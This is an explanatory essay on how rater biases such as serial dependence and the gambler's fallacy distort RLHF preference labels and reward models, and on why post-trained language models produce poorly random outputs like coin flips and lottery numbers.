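A scale doesn't always lead to assimilation. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a contrast effect noticed by one of the people who scored texts for subjectivity. After several highly subjective texts in a row, this person felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower scores. This is one person's impression, but it shows why the form of the answer can't be the whole explanation. The tasks that Mathur and colleagues compared also differed in subject, length and difficulty. To find out what determines the direction of the effect, someone would have to give people the same texts in the same order and change only the form of the answer.

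Both effects might also occur in the same session. A rater could stay near the last score they gave while also finding the current answer poor compared with the previous one. If the two effects were equally strong, β₁ would be zero even though the previous item affected every rating.

### Why averaging doesn't always help

Mathur and colleagues also grouped the translations by whether the previous one was low, medium or high quality. When they used one worker's score for each translation, those that followed a high-quality translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-quality one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12.

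The gap persisted because all the workers saw the translations in the same order. A good translation just before a mediocre one raised every worker's score for the mediocre one. If each worker had seen a different random order, the same translation would have followed good ones for some workers and bad ones for others, and most of the effect would have cancelled out.

The gap of 0.12 is a slightly uncertain measure of the effect. There were only 12 batches of 100 items, so the translations that happened to follow good ones may have been slightly better themselves. The regression controls for quality and implies a smaller gap of about 0.07 between the top and bottom thirds. But it uses the workers' average score to measure quality, and that score already contains the shared error, so the regression probably understates the effect.

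Serial dependence was much less of a problem for comparisons between translation systems. Each system's output appeared at random places in the batches, so it followed good and bad translations about equally often. Over enough sentences, the errors should cancel out in the system's average, though they remain in the scores of individual sentences. Unlike luck in sampling, serial dependence distorts the individual labels that a reward model learns from.

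### Changes over a session

Ratings can also depend on how long someone has been working. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied 908 people who labelled tweets for hate speech or offensive language in randomly ordered batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

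This effect depends on a tweet's position in the session and needn't involve the previous tweet. The researchers suspect tiredness or boredom, though people may also have become used to offensive language as they read more of it. The researchers couldn't test for contrast or assimilation, because everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. If raters of AI outputs change in the same way, a harmful answer will be more likely to pass late in a session than early, whatever came just before it.

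Tired people may also repeat themselves. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in the South African language Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, with two rarer labels for unclear cases. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end, most consistently for two of the students. Meanwhile, agreement between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers took the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling without much thought.

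A calculation from the dataset's mix of labels makes this less certain. About 43% of the released tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If someone labelled independent tweets in these proportions, the average run would be

1 / [1 − (0.43² + 0.42² + 0.15²)] ≈ 1.6.

The early runs were therefore a little shorter than chance would produce, and the later ones a little longer. Early over-alternation followed by autopilot would fit these figures, but so would a change in the mix of tweets. Because people rating AI outputs may also go on autopilot, a developer can't assume that errors always make raters switch too often. Raters might alternate too much in the morning, when they are careful, and too little in the afternoon, when they are tired, and an average over the whole day could hide both errors.

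### What researchers know about AI preference labels

No published study appears to have directly tested whether raters' mistaken ideas about chance change their preference labels. Several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt the labels, but each either measured a different problem or proposed one without measuring it.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where a person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They based these judgements on the content of the exchange and didn't check what the person had rated just before, so serial dependence could have caused some of the differences.

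The study's second dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that inconsistent raters can skew results as well as add noise. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts on a 100-point scale, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The participants rated users' requests, not AI answers, and the study doesn't show whether removing the least consistent people would produce a better model.

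In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their answer is changed. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The raters did not report the swap in 91% of these trials. Some defended the rejected response in detail, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they partly remembered it.

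The experiment suggests that developers can't detect serial dependence by asking raters to explain their choices. A rater who picked an answer partly because the last three winners were on the other side could probably give a convincing reason based on the text. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of order or beliefs about chance. It also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because someone can choose for a good reason and forget the details a minute later.

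Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress from long exposure to distressing material makes raters increasingly favour answers that offer immediate emotional support. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters. Their reasoning about averages also applies to serial dependence. If a condition affects a fraction f of labels and changes the chance of preferring one answer by δ, the average changes by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a change of 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, and adding more raters does not reduce that shift.

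Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that preference datasets often include the time of each label but don't reliably identify the rater, and usually lack a record of what the rater had already seen. Without that information, nobody can reconstruct the order of each rater's labels, so a large public dataset may be useless for measuring serial dependence.

Some evidence suggests that any effect of one judgement on the next is limited when the task is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people who rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale never changed their rating by more than one point when they saw the pair again much later. The preceding items were presumably different the second time, so they can't have had a large effect, though they could have had a small one. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their slight preferences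 so unreliably that the researchers trained and tested their model only on pairs with a strong preference. A false expectation would also influence slight preferences the most.

### Could the same thing happen when raters compare two answers?

Most of the evidence concerns decisions about one item at a time, while preference labels usually compare two, which could reduce the effect of contrast. If an excellent answer makes the next two answers look worse by the same amount, the rater's choice between them won't change. It could still change if contrast affects one of them more, for example because only one resembles the earlier answer.

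The gambler's fallacy could still affect raters who compare answers side by side. A rater who has chosen the left answer several times in a row may feel that the right one is due to win. If the screen shows which model wrote each answer, the rater may also feel that a model that keeps winning is due to lose. When the models are anonymous and their positions are shuffled, the fallacy only adds noise to the ratings.

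The formula for reversed decisions can show roughly how many labels the previous choice might change. Suppose raters choose each side equally often when two answers are close. If they were as prone to reversal as umpires are on pitches near the edge of the strike zone, the previous choice would change about 2% of these close labels. An effect as large as the one in the event-order task would change about 7%, and one as large as the effect among moderate loan officers on flat pay would change about 11%. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because they borrow effects from very different work. Even the largest is much smaller than the 41% of slight preferences that raters failed to repeat after three days.

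A direct test would need a record of each rater's choices in order, with the pairs shuffled separately for each rater. It would need about 6,400 close comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the umpires' on difficult pitches, and about 400 for an effect as large as the one in the event-order task.

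## What serial errors do to a reward model

If raters tend to switch sides after each choice, some preference labels will be wrong. How much this harms a reward model depends less on the number of wrong labels than on whether they consistently favour the same kind of answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually train reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. It treats each choice as partly random. If Δ is the reward of the left answer minus the reward of the right one, then

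probability of choosing left = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is called the logistic function. Equally good answers each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73.1% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95.3%. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model until it makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that only the two answers affect the label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything else that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others across all hidden contexts.

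A rater's previous choice is one such context. Adding it to the formula gives

probability of choosing left = σ(Δ + γs),

where s is +1 if the rater last chose left and −1 if the rater last chose right. A negative γ describes a rater who tends to switch sides, and a positive γ one who tends to repeat. The calculations below use γ = −0.28, half the largest coefficient that Mathur and colleagues found in labels for text. The halving is needed because they coded the previous label as 0 or 1, while s moves by 2 when the side changes. Nobody has measured γ for AI preference labels, so the results are illustrations.

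### When the software shuffles the sides

Suppose one answer is better by 1 and the software assigns sides at random. Half the time, the better answer appears on the side the rater has just chosen, and its chance of winning falls to σ(0.72) = 67.3%. Otherwise, its chance rises to σ(1.28) = 78.2%. The average is 72.8%, compared with 73.1% for a rater with no such habit. A reward model trained on these labels would estimate the difference as 0.98 instead of 1.

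The two errors almost cancel. The better answer loses 5.8 percentage points when the habit works against it and gains only 5.1 when the habit works in its favour, because σ flattens as it approaches 100%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive a formula for the same kind of shrinkage in AI judges, which are language models that compare other models' answers. Many of these judges favour whichever answer comes first. Showing every pair in both orders stops this from helping one answer over the other, but the estimated effect of quality still shrinks. For answers of similar quality, it is multiplied by about

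1 − D², where D = tanh(β / 2).

Here β is the strength of the preference for the first position, and D is the judge's rate of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus its rate of choosing the second. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so the estimated effect of quality is 36% of the true effect. When Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 AI judges, the observed shrinkage closely matched the prediction.

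When sides are shuffled, the same formula applies to the serial term, with γ in place of β. A γ of −0.28 gives a shrinkage of 1.9%. A shrinkage of 21% would require a γ of about −1, at which a rater switches sides on 73% of close pairs.

Even a larger shrinkage wouldn't change which answers rank highest, given enough data. The habit pulls every win rate towards 50% but never across it, so better answers still have higher average win rates. Developers use a penalty to limit how far training moves a language model from its starting point. Making all the rewards 2% smaller has the same effect as making that penalty about 2% stronger, and developers choose its strength anyway. The main drawback is that detecting a small difference in quality takes about 4% more labels.

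Individual labels remain distorted. When two answers are equally good, a rater who has just chosen left has a 43% chance of choosing left again, while a rater who has just chosen right has a 57% chance of choosing left. This matters when someone uses single labels, for example to study why a rater rejected a particular answer. A reward model is less affected because it learns from features that many pairs share, such as a correct calculation or a rambling introduction. Errors that are unrelated to those features tend to cancel across pairs, although a model that memorises individual pairs will also memorise their errors.

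### When an answer's side depends on the last choice

Suppose one kind of answer always appears on the side the rater chose in the previous comparison. If it is exactly as good as its rivals, it wins only σ(−0.28) = 43% of the time instead of half. If something in the text distinguishes this kind of answer, the reward model will learn to score it 0.28 lower.

Some real collection schemes create such a link. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, collected through a website that showed users two images for a prompt they had written. When a user chose one, the website kept it and replaced the other with a new image, so the next comparison had the previous winner on the side just chosen. The website collected 968,965 rankings for 66,798 prompts, or about 15 per prompt, so most comparisons probably included a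 previous winner.

Kirstain and colleagues didn't measure serial errors, and the win rates alone wouldn't show them. A previous winner is usually a good image, so if users always recognised the better of two images, it would beat a new random image two times out of three. A lower rate could mean that users tend to switch sides, or that the images are hard to tell apart. If a previous winner is better by 1, a γ of −0.28 makes the difference look like 0.72, a loss of 28% instead of 2%. Users who grow attached to the image they chose would have a positive γ, which would make the difference look too large.

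Keeping each model on its own side causes a milder problem. Suppose model A is always on the left and its answers are better by 1. Raters will usually have just chosen left, so a tendency to switch sides usually works against A. In the long run A wins 70.5% of comparisons, which understates the difference as 0.87. If the models are equally good, each still wins half the time, so the tendency doesn't create a false difference.

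Mathur and colleagues point out that an organiser could also deliberately raise or lower a translation system's score by always placing its output just after a good or a bad translation.

Training can turn a small error in the rewards into a large change in behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show this with a standard formula for the ideal result of training. If an error adds Δr to the difference in reward between two answers, it multiplies the odds of the model giving one answer instead of the other by

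exp(Δr / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their example, a shift in raters' preferences from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the difference in reward. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, that would make the favoured answer's odds 3.3 times as high. A false penalty of 0.28 would cut an answer's odds to about a sixteenth. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, so these figures show how errors can grow, not how much they do.

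### When more labels help

More labels reduce independent noise. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points with 100 independent labels and 0.5 with 10,000. But if one of two equally good answers always appears on the side the rater just chose, its measured win rate will approach 43% instead of 50%, and collecting more labels the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

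Raters can also share an error because they all see the pairs in the same order, as happened with the translation scores. Adding raters doesn't correct this error, but adding new pairs can help a reward model, because the preceding choice will favour different kinds of answer in different pairs.

Correlation between raters is a separate problem from a shared shift in their average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate it with the *design effect*, a standard measure of how much information a survey loses when its respondents come in similar groups:

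design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Correlation makes the average less precise, while a shared shift makes it wrong even if the raters are otherwise independent. Nobody has measured ρ for preference raters, so the figure of 48 is also just an example.

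Adding AI judges doesn't guarantee independent evidence either, because judges built from similar models or given similar instructions can make the same mistakes. *JABER* (2026) presents a method for checking labels in which agreement between judges can mean either that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss damage from wrong labels. Wu trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and swapping 33% halved it in a larger one. Yet swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay the same while the gaps shrink.

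Wu also found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Serial errors are also concentrated in close pairs, but they would do much less damage because Wu reversed the label on every close pair, whereas a γ of −0.28 would change about 7% of those labels. With shuffled sides, those changes also wouldn't consistently favour the worse answer.

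### Correcting for biased raters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to deal with biased raters: avoid situations that produce extreme bias, or correct for it by working backwards from a model of how people behave. For serial errors, the simplest correction is to record s and estimate γ along with the rewards. Statisticians have used Bradley–Terry models with a term for item order since the 1970s. Liu and colleagues' method includes an order term for each AI judge. On one set of comparisons, it moved GPT-4 from second place to first, which matched the ranking from human votes.

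This correction works only if the data can be used to separate the effect of order from that of quality. *DIAL* (2026) notes that, in such models, this depends on which comparisons the data contain. If one kind of answer is always on the side just chosen, the developer can estimate only the sum Δ + γ. A win rate of 43% could then mean that the answer is equally good and raters tend to switch sides, or that it is worse by 0.28 and they don't. If the sides are shuffled, the same kind of answer appears on both, and the developer can estimate Δ and γ separately.

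Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, take a different approach and give suspect labels less weight. They multiply the difference in reward by a number β, so that the probability of a choice is σ(βΔ). Standard training sets β to 1 for every label. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate D, here the probability that a label reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

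β = σ(k(θ − D)).

The larger experiment used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A label with a 30% chance of bias got a β of 0.95, while one with a 50% chance got 0.05 and so had almost no effect on training.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases, and simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of the labels. The table shows how often the trained model answered correctly on the larger dataset, which covered 29 biases. Before training, the model was right 42.4% of the time.

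| Biased labels for each correct label | Standard training | With adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended on whether the language model could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases where it was more than 85% accurate, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the increase was at most one point.

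Identifying questions that tend to cause bias also wasn't enough. In a smaller experiment, adjusting β on that basis alone gave 9.4% correct answers, about the same as standard training. This is expected, because reducing the weight of every label on a question leaves the biased labels in the majority. For the same reason, a developer who gave less weight to every label after a streak would discard information without correcting the direction of the error.

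Horter and colleagues' results don't show that the method would correct serial errors. Their smaller dataset includes the gambler's fallacy, but as questions about chance, where the wrong answer contains the mistake. When a rater picks the right-hand essay because the left one has won three times, nothing in either essay shows why, so a language model that sees only the prompt, the answers and the label can't detect the error. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

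*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and tested how well a program could infer their goals from their actions. When the program treated a systematically biased person as merely inconsistent, it sometimes did worse than if it had learned nothing from them. But with the right model of the bias, it could often learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed. A known serial habit can also be informative. If a rater usually switches sides, choosing the left answer is stronger evidence for that answer when their previous choice was also left than when it was right.

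Getting the model right is difficult. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases of simulated agents from their behaviour, with a neural network representing how the agents planned. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the losses from the network's inaccuracies outweighed the gains from learning the biases. The formula that Dandekar and colleagues proposed adds only the rater's belief about the AI system, so it is easier to fit, but it will give misleading results if raters don't think that way.

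### Telling a bias from a preference

A deeper objection to all these methods is that one action can fit very different combinations of goals and mistakes. A student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline may have underestimated the work, or may not have minded being late. Shah and colleagues use a similar example to show this.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing more behaviour can't solve this problem by itself. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of goals if you make the right assumptions about how the person turns goals into actions. For example, someone who pursues their goals perfectly acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and always chooses the worst action for achieving them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd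 explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. An observer has to assume something about what people want or how they reason that can't be learned from their behaviour.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result about a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 20% of its failures for successes. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two users made them.

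An observer who can intervene sometimes does better. Biechy and colleagues consider a user with confirmation bias, who tends to disregard failures of an option they trust. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, but the biased user will probably keep choosing it. This test can fail if the user's errors don't depend on what they believe.

Serial errors are easier to identify than most biases because the developer controls the order of the pairs. If the software randomizes that order and the side on which each answer appears, the side a rater last chose is unrelated to which side has the better answer now. Once the analysis accounts for a general preference for the left or the right, any link between one choice and the next must come from the rater.

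Calling that link an error still assumes that the label should describe how a response would strike someone who hadn't read the earlier ones. A rater who has just read a rhyming poem about autumn may enjoy a second one less, and so choose the other poem. The choice is an honest report of what the rater prefers at that moment.

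## When the output itself is supposed to be random

People sometimes ask a language model for random output, such as twenty coin flips, a random number or a shuffled list. Unlike an essay, a list of coin flips has no facts or argument to judge, so a rater has little to go on except how random it looks. A mistaken idea of chance can therefore determine the label by itself.

A rater can label an essay correctly even if it was a lucky draw, but can't tell from one coin flip whether the flips are random, because randomness is a property of the process that produces them. Similarly, a single "7" doesn't show whether a model picks every number equally often or always picks 7. A long sequence contains more evidence, but people tend to misread it.

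### What a reward for looking random would teach

In Falk and Konold's ratings, which ran from 0 to 1, sequences that alternated on half of their steps scored 0.83, and sequences that alternated on 70% scored 1.00. Suppose a developer used these ratings as rewards for a model that began as a perfect imitation of a fair coin. Under the formula for ideal training, with an illustrative penalty λ of 0.1, a given 70% sequence that was once as likely as a given 50% sequence becomes exp(0.17/0.1), or about 5.5, times as likely. Over all sequences of 21 flips, the average alternation rate rises from 50% to about 60%, which is roughly how often people alternate when they make up coin flips.

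The same kind of reward would also reduce variety when a model picks single numbers. Suppose the model picks each number from 1 to 10 equally often, and raters find 7 slightly more random-looking than the rest, by 0.3 on the reward scale. Ideal training with the same λ would multiply the odds of 7 relative to any other number by 20, so the model would answer 7 about 69% of the time.

If a playlist has five songs by each of two artists, a truly random shuffle avoids playing the same artist twice in a row only 0.8% of the time. A listener may have good reason to want the artists spread out, but that is a request for variety. If the listener asks for a "random" order and rates the playlist on how well it spreads out the artists, the rating doesn't show whether they wanted randomness or variety.

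### Coin flips by language models

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six models to "Flip 20 coins" or "Flip 20 fair coins" and compared the results with those of a fair coin and with earlier data from people. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2023 or 2024.

Every model switched between heads and tails too often. In eight flips, most averaged around 5 switches, compared with 3.5 for a fair coin and about 4.2 for people. Long streaks were rarer than in human sequences, and three heads in a row hardly ever appeared. Over 94% of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of human ones. In one test, GPT-4, an extreme case, gave heads a probability of about 0.1% after a single head and 99.6% after a single tail.

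Raising the temperature broke up the most rigid patterns, but most models still averaged about five changes. It also produced tokens unrelated to coins. At a temperature of 1.5, 80% of Llama 3.1's replies and 45% of GPT-4's contained no usable sequence.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg then tested several explanations:

- The output format matters but isn't the whole cause. When Llama 3 wrote the letters without spaces, its alternation rate fell from 65% to 38%, so it became too streaky. GPT-4's rate fell only from 68% to 60%.
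- The models weren't reciting stored sequences. When they had to continue the start of one of their own sequences, they matched the original flips only about half the time, as chance would. Llama 3 was a partial exception, since 97% of its sequences opened with HTHH.
- Coin flips are rare in ordinary text. A search of about two million documents found 13 genuine sequences on a statistics question-and-answer site and almost none elsewhere.
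- The bias isn't specific to coins. It also appeared with random walks, strings of bits and the assignment of patients to treatment or control. The medical version produced the most alternation, 80% for Llama 3.1.

These tests rule out simple copying, but not the influence of human ideas about chance. The search covered a small part of the text that models are trained on, and none of the examples and preference labels that developers use later. Van Koevering and Kleinberg leave open whether RLHF makes the bias worse.

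### Newer models

Measurements from 2026 show that the problem persists in newer models, though most of them concern single numbers rather than alternation. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six current systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each and always in a new conversation. With fair draws, the chance of any combination appearing twice in 200 attempts is about 1 in 700. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different combinations, and one, 7 14 22 31 38 46, made up half of its answers. Grok 4.5 was the most varied, with 93 combinations, but its most common one still made up 22.5% of its answers. Żatuchin didn't check whether the companies' servers were reusing stored answers, which would exaggerate the repetition.

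The six systems' favourite combinations are spread out, as people expect random numbers to be. In every favourite, the numbers are all at least four apart, which is true of only about 10% of fair lottery draws. About half of fair draws contain two consecutive numbers, but none of the favourites does.

The wording and language of a request also affect how evenly a model chooses. Grok gave its favourite answer 8% of the time, but 72% of the time when the request mentioned a lottery. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models split coin tosses nearly evenly in one language but almost always chose the same side in another. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model chose heads in 85% of coin flips, 7 in 97% of picks from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of picks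 from 1 to 100. When the request ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of its answers.

### Randomness before and after post-training

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with training on preference labels or other rewards.

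West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, each in a small and a large size. They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each model. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform. They favoured 7 only slightly, whereas one post-trained version gave 7 most of the time. Raising the temperature didn't make the post-trained models' answers as uniform as the base model's, because much of the added variety was invalid answers.

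West and Potts also asked models for ten random numbers at once. Some of the large post-trained models used the 11 possible numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Post-trained models most often repeated no number, while base models most often had three repeats. Three is also the most common result for ten fair draws from 11 numbers, which have only a 0.15% chance of being all different. A rater who checked only whether the numbers were well spread would prefer the less random sequences.

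Unpredictability helps in games. In rock paper scissors, the models played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that knew how likely they were to make each move. The large base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's own post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. In a game of hide and seek that an ideal player would win about 85% of the time, the base model won 76% and the post-trained version won 31%.

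The last task was to write four-line poems. People compared poems by the large base model and two post-trained models on four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on every topic, but never the one judged most pleasant. The raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. This fits the idea that preference labels discourage unusual writing, but there were only five poems per model on each topic.

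Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, confirmed the result for numbers by calculating the probability that each model assigned to each answer, rather than by sampling. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model's distribution was less uniform. Gemma 3 4B's probability of choosing 17 from the numbers 1 to 30 rose from 3% to more than 99.9%. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

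### Is human feedback the cause?

These comparisons show that post-training reduces randomness, but post-training includes much more than human feedback. West and Potts' results suggest that several stages contribute. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was already less random than the base model, but usually more random than the versions also trained on preference labels.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained for step-by-step reasoning lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during preference training. The version trained to answer directly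 lost 38% and then 23% in the same two stages. A third version, which skipped both stages and learned only from automatic rewards, kept 93%.

The largest losses therefore came while the models were imitating examples written by other AI models. GPT models had also judged some of the preference pairs. So a large loss of diversity doesn't require human ratings, though they could still contribute indirectly, because people's preferences may have shaped the models that wrote the examples.

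Some of the lost diversity was also not worth keeping, because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. A loss of diversity isn't inevitable, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave answers either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

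### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters prefer familiar, predictable text, and that training on this preference makes a model repeat its most typical answers. This preference is different from misjudging chance.

One test used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Answers with higher probability under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness scores, and the result was clear with two different base models. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. More probable wording may also be easier to follow, in which case the raters were partly rewarding clarity.

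Zhang and colleagues express the preference as

reward = true quality + α log p,

where p is the probability that the base model gives the answer and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Among equally good answers, ideal training then makes the new probability proportional to

p^(1 + α/λ).

Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the exponent is 4, and the probabilities become 87%, 11% and 2%.

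This preference differs from a mistaken belief about chance. Someone who likes a familiar joke isn't wrong about any probability, and learning statistics wouldn't change their taste. The two also affect a model differently. If a base model gives heads and tails equally often, a preference for typical text leaves them equal, because raising equal probabilities to the same power keeps them equal. If the base model gives heads 60% of the time, the same exponent of 4 increases that to 84%. A reward for looking random could instead make a fair model alternate between heads and tails too often.

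Ansari's figures allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. If post-training only strengthened what was already typical, each post-trained model should have the same favourite number as its base model. For numbers from 1 to 30, only 3 of the 15 pairs matched. The base models also chose multiples of ten about as often as expected by chance, while the post-trained models almost never chose them. A preference for numbers that look random could explain that change better than a preference for typical ones. But the base and post-trained models were given differently worded prompts, many base models had only a weak favourite, and Ansari didn't test whether human habits in the training data caused the change. None of these experiments asked people to rate how random a model's numbers looked.

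Zhang and colleagues' own results also suggest that raters' taste isn't the main cause. On a poetry task, the diversity score fell from 45% for the base model to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after preference training, so about 70% of the drop came before the model had learned from any preference labels.

### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called *verbalized sampling*, which requires only a change to the request. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In their experiments, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. On the poetry task, it kept the fully trained model's diversity at about 30%.

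Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, jokes requested as a list averaged 2.93, and jokes from verbalized sampling averaged 3.01. The gain over a plain list was larger for poems, from 2.07 to 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse.

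Coin flips have to be random, unlike a varied list of jokes, and a model can use a random number generator to produce them. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models produce fairly good random numbers if they can use tools or work through a generator's steps. Raters could discourage even this solution, because a rater who finds a fair generator's ordinary streaks suspicious may prefer a sequence that the model made up.

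## Showing confidence and variation to people who misjudge chance

A developer can tell readers how far to trust an answer by attaching a confidence percentage to it, or by showing several sampled outputs instead of one. Readers who misjudge chance can misinterpret both, because they have to judge the percentage from a few results or the model from a few samples.

### Checking 80% confidence against 20 answers

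A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it marks "80% confident" are right. One wrong answer doesn't contradict the 80%, because one in five of those answers is expected to be wrong. To judge calibration, a user has to check a set of answers, and few users keep track of a large set.

If a calibrated system gives 20 independent answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, an average of 16 will be right, but only 22% of such sets will contain exactly 16 right answers. In about 9% of sets, 13 or fewer will be right, so the system appears to be right at most 65% of the time.

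Wrong answers also cluster. Let aₙ be the chance that n answers contain no two wrong ones in a row. Such a set must end either in a right answer or in a right answer followed by a wrong one, so

aₙ = 0.8aₙ₋₁ + 0.16aₙ₋₂, with a₀ = a₁ = 1.

This gives a₂₀ = 0.51, so about 49% of sets contain at least two wrong answers in a row even though the system is working normally.

A user who believes in the law of small numbers would misjudge the total number of right answers more than the chance of a cluster of wrong ones. Suppose the user thinks of the AI's answers as balls drawn from an urn of ten, two of them wrong, which is refilled after every ten draws. Over 20 answers, this user would put the chance of seeing two wrong answers in a row at 39%, which is not far off, but would expect exactly 16 right answers and think 13 impossible.

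A score of 13 is still some reason for suspicion. An overconfident system that was right only 70% of the time would score 13 or less in 39% of sets, about 4.5 times as often as the calibrated one. A user would need about 140 answers, all marked 80%, to tell the two apart reliably.

Researchers' own measures have the same problem. A common one, *expected calibration error*, sorts answers into bands by confidence and calculates

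error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|.

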